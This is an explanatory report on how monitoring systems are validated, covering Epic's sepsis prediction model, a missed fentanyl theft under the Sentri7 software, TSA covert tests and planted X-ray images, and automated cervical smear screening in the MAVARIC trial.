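In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They found sepsis in 2,552 stays, using either federal surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. The published figures imply these results at the threshold of 6.

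| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score was above the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

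Staff could learn very little from the absence of an alert. A patient without one still had a 5.4% chance of sepsis, compared with 6.6% for the average patient.

Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

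Many of the alerts would also have been unnecessary because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics. That is one such patient for every 38 flagged, counting those without sepsis.

### Why the developer's figures were higher

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, although clinicians sometimes miss it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given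 its definition of sepsis, but he considered that definition of little use to hospitals or patients.

The timing of the alert also matters. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) calculated the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. It treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

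| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. An alert after the order may be correct, but it gives the clinician no new information. Before the order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

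The drop in AUC may be partly due to the model's use of antibiotics as an input, which can raise the score after a doctor has already decided to treat. Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record holds less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore be due to the harder task. Under either explanation, the model would not have given a hospital the early warning it wanted.

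*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for the first version of the model, tested on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within six hours, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

Accuracy also depends on the patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a comparison of hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Even a correctly reported average from the developer can therefore be wrong for a particular hospital.

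### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

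The last point is the strongest, because a monitor is most useful for the patients whom staff overlook. The threshold is a weaker defence. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients across all thresholds.

### The second version

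Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ damage.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. By August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the original.

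The researchers compared the four systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of the sepsis cases in their analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share caught if those count as misses | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

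The study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour, before the laboratory had returned a blood count. The model's scores are unreliable at that stage, and Epic advises ignoring them. Excluding them is reasonable for studying the remaining scores, but these patients have sepsis too. The last row of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how much the catch rate falls if they are included.

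The high AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth may partly reflect their many short visits, since patients with minor complaints are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues found a similar pattern in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

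The same study applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same patients. The definitions identified 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. At thresholds chosen to balance misses against false alarms, 6% to 11% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the definition.

The new version seems better at warning before treatment. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, its AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test. In their discussion, they report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognise sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. Still, 0.75 is far above the original model's 0.47.

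*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports a less favourable result. It covers 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, where the new version ran without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score. When they instead checked hour by hour whether each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a clinician needs to know, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right.

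The AUC dropped to 0.53 when the researchers also muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals often do to limit alarm fatigue. Early false alarms had silenced later, correct alerts, much as U.S. Bank's 90-day rule had done. A tuned model might do better, and the first alert may already have led a nurse to watch the patient more closely. But the result shows that a hospital should test the model together with its muting rule, since the rule changes which alerts staff receive.

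None of these studies measured whether alerts saved lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. They caution that staff may also have begun to identify milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if treatment had not improved.

### The missing fentanyl at Erlanger

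Hospitals also use software to detect staff who steal drugs. It compares the records of electronic medicine cabinets with patients' charts and looks for doses that nobody gave to a patient or recorded as waste. Erlanger Baroness, a large hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used a program called Sentri7. *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a June 2026 KFF Health News report published by CBS News, describes what happened there, based largely on an order from the state nursing board.

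According to the order, colleagues reported around 30 June 2025 that a nurse anaesthetist was slurring his words and swaying with his eyes closed while on duty. He failed a drug test and lost his job. He later admitted that since March he had been taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The hospital then audited his records for those four months and found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, as well as other inconsistencies that the order states the software should have flagged.

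The order therefore supports the conclusion that the monitoring failed but does not establish why. It settled a disciplinary case against the nurse and was not a technical investigation of the software. It mentions that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" without explaining the term. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, the company behind Sentri7, denied that the software has such a phase, saying that it trains on nine to twelve months of a hospital's past data before it starts monitoring. She was speaking generally, not about Erlanger.

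Outside experts offered other explanations. Terri Vidals, who runs a consultancy on drug theft, suspected user error, because leftover drugs that go missing are among the easiest things for this software to detect. Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, thought such programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. The hospital and Wolters Kluwer declined to explain what had happened, and two state agencies had no further documents. The problem could have been the software, its settings, the data it received or the way staff used it.

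It is also unclear how many of the thefts any such program could have caught. Even one theft a week from March to June would total more than a dozen, well above the five or so missed occasions in the audit. The other inconsistencies may account for the rest. But if the nurse sometimes recorded a dose as discarded and then took it, the records would have matched, and software that only compares records could not have flagged those thefts.

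The published evidence for Sentri7 was encouraging. In a 2022 study, researchers ran it on two years of data from ten hospitals, including records for 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. It detected all 22, from one week to 18 months earlier than people had. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software.

This test has the verification bias described earlier, because it included only thieves who had already been caught. The sample was also so small that, even for thieves of the same kind, finding all 22 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in eight.

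Hospitals do not have to report failures of this software, so a buyer cannot look up how often it has missed a theft elsewhere. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Hospitals can share such cases there voluntarily.

### What a hospital needs to test for itself

A hospital can start by running the software in shadow mode on its own patients, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. The four health systems in the 2026 validation could not run both versions in shadow mode at once because their staff already depended on the old one.

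The hospital should choose its definition of sepsis in advance and count only alerts that arrive early enough to change treatment. It should also set its own threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of its cases, possibly far less. The hospital should break down the results by department, because a good average can hide a ward where the model barely works. Patients who never receive a usable score should count as misses.

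Confirmed thefts are too few to measure a catch rate this way. A pharmacist can instead arrange for a colleague to remove a vial and leave it unaccounted for, then check whether an alert reaches the person who should investigate. Doing this in an operating room as well as on a ward would test Smith's explanation directly.

Software trained on a hospital's past data may learn to treat drug theft as normal. The Wolters Kluwer executive said that every health system has had drug theft at some point and probably has it now. If so, the months of training data may include thefts that nobody noticed. It is unknown whether this happened at Erlanger, but a buyer can ask how the vendor guards against it.

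### How a working monitor gets worse

A model that is accurate when installed can later lose accuracy, either gradually or suddenly. This loss, called drift, happens when the patients, the data or the way people work no longer match the conditions under which the model was trained and tested. For example, a hospital that opens a cancer unit treats more of the patients for whom the first Epic model was least accurate.

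Changes in coding can make a model's scores wrong without causing an error message. At Mass General Brigham, staff had to match each of the model's inputs to the corresponding field in the hospital's records. The model can produce a score even when some inputs are missing, and if the oxygen delivery field is blank, it assumes the patient is breathing ordinary air. If a software update renamed that field, patients on oxygen could be scored as healthier than they were. Scores would still arrive every 15 minutes, so a heartbeat check would not detect the problem.

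Clinical practice changes too, sometimes because of the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, and the alert is more likely to count as correct. Early treatment can also prevent organ damage, so that a useful alert is counted as a false alarm. In the four-system validation, Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had stayed at their historical levels, which suggests that the new alerts had not much changed the number of sepsis cases recorded.

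Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift. But the study lasted less than six months. Clinicians also never saw the scores, so the study could not have detected any drift that alerts cause by changing what clinicians do.

A hospital can watch for some of these problems with little effort by tracking how often each input is missing and what share of patients in each department cross the threshold. A sudden change in either is a reason to investigate. Steady figures are weaker evidence that the model is still working, because it could flag the same number of patients each week but the wrong ones. To check for this, the hospital has to repeat the validation from time to time and after any major change to its records system or patient population. Each validation has to include a review of patients who never triggered an alert.

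## Airport checkpoints: covert tests and planted images

In a seeded test, a tester puts a known anomaly into the stream to see whether it is caught, as when a pharmacist leaves a vial unaccounted for to see whether an alert follows. Airport security depends on seeded tests because real attacks are too rare to measure how well screening works. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs or oversees screening at American airports, handles about 5.5 million carry-on items a day, according to *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019), testimony by an official of the Inspector General's office that audits TSA. If there were one bomb a year, it would be one in about two billion items, so reopening a random sample of cleared bags would almost certainly find none, however often officers missed them.

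### The checkpoint as a chain

An X-ray machine produces an image of a carry-on bag, and an officer decides whether anything in it looks dangerous. If so, an officer searches the bag and must find and recognise the item. Passengers often walk through a body scanner, whose software marks the location of anything unusual with a box on a generic outline of a body. An officer then has to work out what caused the alarm.

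A threat gets through if any one step fails. Suppose the X-ray officer stops 90% of bags containing a threat, and the search finds the threat in 80% of those. The checkpoint then catches 72% of threats (0.9 × 0.8), although a test of the X-ray officer alone would give 90%.

TSA uses two kinds of seeded test at working checkpoints. Threat image projection adds a picture of a threat, such as a gun, to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. In a covert test, a tester poses as a passenger and tries to carry a mock weapon or explosive through the checkpoint.

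| | Planted image | Covert test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether an officer recognises a stored image during normal work | Whether machines, officers and procedures together stop a real object |
| How often it can run | Often enough for a monthly score per officer | Much less often, since each test needs a tester |
| What it cannot show | Whether the machine would have shown a real item clearly, or a search would have found it | How well one officer usually performs, or what would happen with a threat nobody tried |

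### Planted images

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the planted images in its 2016 report *Aviation Security*. TSA uses the images to monitor officers, keep them attentive and give them practice with items they rarely see. An officer whose monthly score falls below TSA's secret target has to take remedial training.

TSA also uses the scores to maintain its image library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and it reassesses images that officers often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. This is sensible for a training tool, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. If TSA removed the images that officers missed most, the average score would rise even if no officer had improved. To measure a trend, an operator should keep some test images unchanged.

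The records also had gaps. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results for the 2013 fiscal year. Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with the planted images switched off because the software was incompatible, and some older machines needed staff to transfer the results by hand. TSA had no procedure for checking that every airport had reported, so headquarters could not easily tell whether an airport had stopped testing or had not sent its results. GAO later marked its recommendation on complete data as closed and implemented.

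### The covert tests of 2015 and 2017

In June 2015 ABC News, citing officials briefed on the results, reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests by the Inspector General's office (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). Government officials then confirmed the figure to CNN (CBS 58, *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*). The official results are classified, and the public summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), omits even the number of tests.

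If the press figure is right and the tests were independent, the true failure rate was probably between 88% and 99%, so 70 tests are enough to establish that it was high.

ABC reported that the tests covered dozens of airports, but the Inspector General said in testimony that November that there were eight, of different sizes (Roth (2015), in *TSA: Security Gaps*). He said that the results were consistent at every airport and that technology, procedures and people had all failed. In one test that ABC described, a machine raised an alarm but the officer who followed it up did not find the mock device, so the test would look like a success if judged only by the alarm.

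In 2013 TSA's head, John Pistole, explained earlier failures of this kind by describing the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit. That explanation fits the 2015 tests poorly, because Roth's testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. The tests covered only the checkpoint, and an attacker would also have to get past intelligence agencies and other layers of security, so a 96% failure rate does not mean that 96% of attackers would succeed.

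The Inspector General's office tested checkpoints again in 2017, at 20 airports. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported a failure rate of more than half. When ABC asked its source whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark," and called the result an improvement on 2015. The 80% figure is rough and rests on one unnamed person, and outsiders cannot calculate its margin of error without knowing the number of tests. Another round in 2019 tested access to secure areas at nine airports, and those results are classified too.

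### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied two reasons a competent person might miss a threat. The first is how long the person has been doing the task. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes experiments Norman Mackworth ran because wartime radar operators had missed signals. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

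People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1 in 100 did, a difference known as the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything seem to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

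Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key. The effect largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in a simulated baggage search and still found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Slips may therefore explain some of the original effect, but probably not the part most relevant to airport screening.

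Trained screeners still miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new TSA officers on simulated bags. The officers found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. When threats were rare, the officers did better after a block of bags with many threats and immediate feedback. Far fewer than 5% of bags at a real checkpoint contain a threat, so the experiment may understate the effect there.

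Planted images may therefore improve detection as well as measure it, because screeners see threats more often. The benefit may last only while the images are in use, so scores measured with them may overstate detection at a checkpoint where they are switched off.

An operator testing any monitoring system that includes human reviewers should therefore mix a few test cases into the normal work over a long period. A test in which half the cases contain a real problem will tend to make the reviewers look better than they are.

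The same applies to people who audit closed alerts, because real alerts can be much rarer in their samples than targets were in these experiments. Adding some known real alerts to the samples would show how many the auditors miss and give them practice at finding real ones.

Software applies the same threshold to every bag and does not get tired, but people may have other advantages, such as noticing things that no rule covers. Roth gives two examples from American borders. In 1999 a customs officer thought a driver was behaving oddly and had his car searched, which uncovered explosives meant for Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer turned away a man who gave evasive answers. Investigators later identified him as an intended September 11 hijacker.

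These successes were chosen in hindsight, without a count of the people whom officers misjudged. TSA tried to make such judgements routine through a programme to spot suspicious behaviour, which employed more than 2,800 people and cost about $878 million between 2007 and 2012. According to Roth, the agency could not show that the programme was cost-effective, and GAO concluded from more than 400 studies that the behavioural signs might not work. People sometimes catch what a machine would miss, but an organisation has to measure how often this happens before relying on it.

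### Who should run the tests

For years, local TSA staff ran most of the covert tests of officers at their own airports. In fiscal year 2015, TSA hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports, and GAO reported in 2016 that the officers did worse on them. TSA suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the officers would not recognise.

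TSA then began sending teams from headquarters to repeat some of the local tests. A second review, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), compared the two sets of results using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. For checked baggage, the two sets agreed within a margin that TSA had set. At the checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three half-year periods, each time by more than the margin. The rates and the margin are secret.

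GAO's staff also watched 22 of these tests. Officers passed every local test that GAO saw and failed many of those run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of local tests routinely stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, an officer said that colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams assembled their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so a test could be easier at one airport than at another.

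TSA sent the local results to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of the agency's performance. People outside TSA who relied on them therefore saw the more flattering of the two sets of results.

A different TSA office, Inspection, tested the whole checkpoint, including its machines and procedures, and took more care to keep its tests secret. It told the airport's security director only just before starting. Its teams tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because news of a test spreads quickly among officers. The office chose airports at random within size groups. It also wrote down in advance which results it would exclude, for example when an officer had met the same test item before. Setting these exclusions in advance prevents testers from dropping inconvenient results later.

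Whoever tests a monitor should therefore be independent of both the people who built it and the people whose performance it will be used to judge. An employee of the vendor led the encouraging study of Sentri7, the software for detecting drug theft, which is a reason to want an independent test. The tests also need to be consistent. TSA eventually decided that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, which uses specially trained teams, standard test items and a sample of airports chosen to represent the country, according to GAO's later updates.

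### Which threats to test

The office that ran the local tests chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgement. It aimed to cover the range of screening procedures and concentrated on steps that officers often got wrong. This is a reasonable way to check whether officers follow the rules, but a poor way to find threats that the rules do not cover.

GAO compared the choices with TSA's 2016 risk assessment, which included 20 attack scenarios involving PreCheck lanes. These lanes give lighter screening to passengers whom TSA considers low-risk. Only one of the 30 scenarios that the office tested in fiscal year 2017 involved such a lane. Inspection instead used both current intelligence and the risk assessment to choose its scenarios. TSA has since tied the choice of local scenarios to its estimates of how likely each attack is.

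Even a good risk assessment covers only the risks its writers thought of. Developers of a monitor are limited in the same way, and they have usually tuned it on the anomalies they know about, so a test drawn from their list will tend to overstate its performance. Some tests should come from people who have not seen that list, and from incidents at other organisations. The operator should withhold some of these cases from the developers, because a case they have used for tuning no longer tests how the monitor handles something new.

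### What 20 detections in 20 tests show

Suppose that a monitor catches all 20 of the anomalies in a seeded test. If the tests are independent, a monitor with a miss rate of 5% would get this result 36% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 10% would get it 12% of the time. The 95% upper bound, calculated as for a random audit that finds no misses, is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

A monitor with a perfect score could therefore be missing up to about 14% of the anomalies. The rule of three gives nearly the same bound, 3/20 or 15%. The table shows how the bound changes with more tests and with a single miss.

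| Number of tests | Upper bound with no misses | Upper bound with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Tests are often not independent. If testers run five tests at each of four airports, results from the same airport will tend to be similar because they involve the same officers and machines. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tests at each airport and ρ is the correlation between results at the same airport. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.25, the divisor is 2, so the 20 tests provide only as much information as 10 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 26%. Spreading the tests over 20 airports would cost more in travel but avoid most of this loss.

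Inspection reports a confidence interval with every detection rate. For one scenario it ran 280 tests at larger airports, which would give a margin of at most about 6 percentage points either way if the tests were independent. But the interval covers only sampling error for the threats and conditions tested. A different threat could have a much higher miss rate.

### Repairs and retests

A failed test is more useful if the testers record why the officer failed. GAO recommended in 2008 that TSA do this. By 2017, testers had to attribute each officer's failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not giving a procedure enough importance. The headquarters testers GAO observed mostly chose the same cause and said they picked it by default after ruling out the other two. A manager using such records could easily order the wrong training.

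TSA found through covert tests that X-ray officers struggled to judge certain kinds of object. In response, it tried new procedures at several airports in 2016, such as having passengers put electronics larger than a phone in a separate bin, which gave officers a clearer image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA later adopted the procedures nationwide.

A retest can show whether a repair has worked. Between 2009 and 2014, TSA spent $540 million on equipment for screening checked baggage and $11 million on training. According to Bumgardner, the Inspector General's office found no improvement when it tested baggage screening again in 2014.

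A retest also has to be large enough to detect a change. Suppose a monitor catches 12 of 20 test anomalies before a repair and 16 of 20 afterwards. The catch rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but the 95% interval for the change runs roughly from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 48. With 100 tests before and 100 after, the same rates would give an interval from a rise of about 8 points to a rise of about 32, enough to conclude that the monitor had improved. The retest should include new variants of the threat as well as the original, in case the repair works only for the item that exposed the problem.

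From 2015, TSA's Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses to a new process meant to ensure they were fixed. Three years later, TSA had closed one, and the others had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three had waited at least four months for TSA to decide which office was responsible. In 2019 TSA set a 60-day limit for that decision and began reviewing each case every quarter, and GAO closed its recommendations because of these new rules. The rules make delays easier to notice, but they don't show that the repairs work.

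Secrecy can also keep problems from being fixed. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported on a new round of covert tests by the Inspector General's office, which had raised concerns that a 2025 change in screening rules had outpaced the technology. The Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Five months after the audit, its recommendations were still open.

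## Cervical smears: slides filed without a human reading

Disease is common enough in cervical screening to count without planted cases, unlike bombs at airport checkpoints. In a British trial, about 1 smear in 70 came from a woman who turned out to need treatment, so researchers could have people read the slides that a machine would have filed unread and see what it had missed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let laboratories file such slides unread since 1998.

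A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A laboratory puts the cells on a glass slide, and a trained reader called a cytoscreener searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells. About nine slides in ten are normal.

### Rereading the negative slides

If a cytoscreener passes an abnormal slide, nobody will notice unless someone looks at it again. Laboratories therefore reread some slides as quality control, but American rules required this for only 10% of slides, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*. If a laboratory picks that 10% at random, it will catch at most about one in ten of its misses.

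English laboratories gave every negative slide a second look of about 90 seconds, known as rapid review. In the paired part of the British trial, the final manual results included 15 high-grade abnormalities (2.4% of all the high-grade results) and 161 low-grade abnormalities that the first reader had called negative.

AutoPap, made by the American company NeoPath, was first used for this kind of rereading. It scanned slides that people had already passed and looked for any that might be abnormal. At the end of 1997 this was still the only use the FDA allowed, according to CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*. An error by the machine did little harm, because a person had already read the slide.

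### What the FDA allowed in 1998

NeoPath also wanted AutoPap to examine slides first, so that people would never have to read some of them. An FDA advisory panel rejected this in September 1996. The company came back with prospective data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*, and the FDA approved the new use in May 1998. The approval record, the FDA's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* (1998), sets these limits:

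- AutoPap could mark up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed as needing no further review.
- It also had to pick out at least 15% for a second manual review.
- Laboratories could use it only on conventional smears, and not on slides they had designated "high risk".

Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which AutoPap produced fewer false negatives and fewer false positives than current practice. These results are for the whole system, including the second reviews, which could have caught more abnormal slides than the laboratories missed by leaving a quarter unread. They therefore do not show how much disease was in the unread quarter.

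The machine later became the FocalPoint Slide Profiler, and in 2001 the FDA extended its approval to one type of liquid-based slide, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. To make a liquid-based slide, the laboratory first rinses the cells into a fluid, which gives a cleaner slide.

FocalPoint ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It puts up to a quarter in the "no further review" category and divides the rest into five groups. If it cannot process a slide, for instance because the slide has too few cells or an unreadable barcode, a person reads it in the normal way. This happened to about 3% of slides in the British trial.

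FocalPoint can also guide the person who reads the remaining slides. A motorised microscope takes the reader to ten small areas, called fields of view. The reader examines the whole slide if any field looks suspicious, and otherwise passes it. A rival product, the ThinPrep Imaging System, shows 22 fields but does not rank slides, so it cannot be used to file any slide unread.

### The MAVARIC trial

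In *MAVARIC* (2011), Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues tested both products at a large Manchester laboratory between 2006 and 2009. They randomly assigned 24,566 slides to manual reading alone and 48,271 to a paired arm, where staff read each slide with the machine's help and then manually.

The manual readers did not know which slides were in the paired arm. Staff left no pen marks during the first reading, and the laboratory used the same new stain on all its ThinPrep slides so that colour would not identify the trial slides. The worse of the two results decided the woman's care. People also read the slides in the "no further review" category, so the trial could test that category without relying on it alone for any woman's care.

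The reference standard was colposcopy, in which a clinician examines the cervix under magnification and takes a biopsy if necessary. Women with high-grade abnormalities were referred directly. Most women with low-grade abnormalities first had a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer, and went on to colposcopy if it was positive.

The main outcome was cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) of grade 2 or worse, written CIN2+. CIN is abnormal tissue that can turn into cancer, and doctors treat it from grade 2 upwards.

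Women with two negative readings did not normally have a colposcopy, so the trial could not measure the true sensitivity of either method. It could still compare them. Let A be the number of cases that both readings found, B those that only the manual reading found, C those that only the assisted reading found, and D those that both missed. The manual reading's sensitivity is (A + B)/(A + B + C + D), and the assisted reading's is (A + C)/(A + B + C + D). Dividing the second by the first removes the unknown D:

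(A + C)/(A + B) = (577 + 31)/(577 + 83) = 0.92.

Assisted reading therefore found 8% fewer cases than manual reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 11%. If manual reading catches 79% of cases, a figure the researchers took from an earlier review, assisted reading catches 6.3 percentage points fewer. They had designed the trial to detect a difference of 5 points. For CIN3 or worse, assisted reading found 5% fewer cases.

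With assisted reading, each cytoscreener got through 60% to 80% more slides a day, and fewer healthy women were sent for colposcopy. But about one in five of the additional referrals from manual reading led to a diagnosis of CIN2+, a yield Kitchener and colleagues considered worthwhile. The cost per case found was almost the same, at £2,892 with the machine and £2,838 without it.

Several earlier studies had favoured the machines. Some compared one period with the next, or compared assisted reading of liquid-based slides with manual reading of conventional smears, and many did not check the results against biopsies. A stronger Scottish evaluation randomly allocated about 110,000 samples to manual or ThinPrep-assisted reading, found similar rates of high-grade abnormality, and concluded that assisted reading was safe. However, it compared readers' grades, not confirmed disease, and nobody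 read the same slide both ways. MAVARIC is better evidence on missed disease, although it covered only one laboratory.

### Abnormal cells that readers saw and passed

The lost sensitivity appears to come mostly from readers missing abnormal cells that the machines had shown them. A panel of three re-examined the fields of view from 61 slides on which only the manual reading had found the abnormality and the woman had CIN2+. The fields from 46 slides contained abnormal cells that the reader had missed. The panel found no abnormality in the fields from the other 15, six of which were "no further review" slides.

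The panel then looked at a sample of the misread slides to find out why. Nearly a quarter had very few cells in the fields, and about a sixth had dense, dark clusters that are hard to interpret. In 18%, the abnormal cells were near the edge of a field. A manual reader moves across the slide in overlapping strips, so a cell at the edge of one view is nearer the middle of the next. Readers who see only 10 or 22 separate fields have no such overlap and cannot compare a doubtful cell with the rest of the slide.

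The panel's result may make the original readers look more careless than they were. Every slide the panel examined came from a woman with CIN2+, whereas most of the slides the original readers examined were normal. The visual search experiments showed that people miss fewer targets when targets are common.

Boredom may also have contributed. Staff in Manchester preferred manual reading, and several found assisted reading more monotonous, although *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists less fatigue and greater job satisfaction among the benefits of machines that guide the reader. Inexperience is a less likely cause, because the disagreements between the two methods were spread evenly over the three years of the trial.

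### The slides nobody would have read

The 8% loss mostly concerns slides that people did look at, so the "no further review" category needs separate figures. FocalPoint's rankings were still available for 20,882 slides. It had put 4,569 of them (21.9%) in the category, and these included 10 of the 321 cases of CIN2+ (3.1%). Four of the 10 were CIN3 or worse, including one early invasive cancer.

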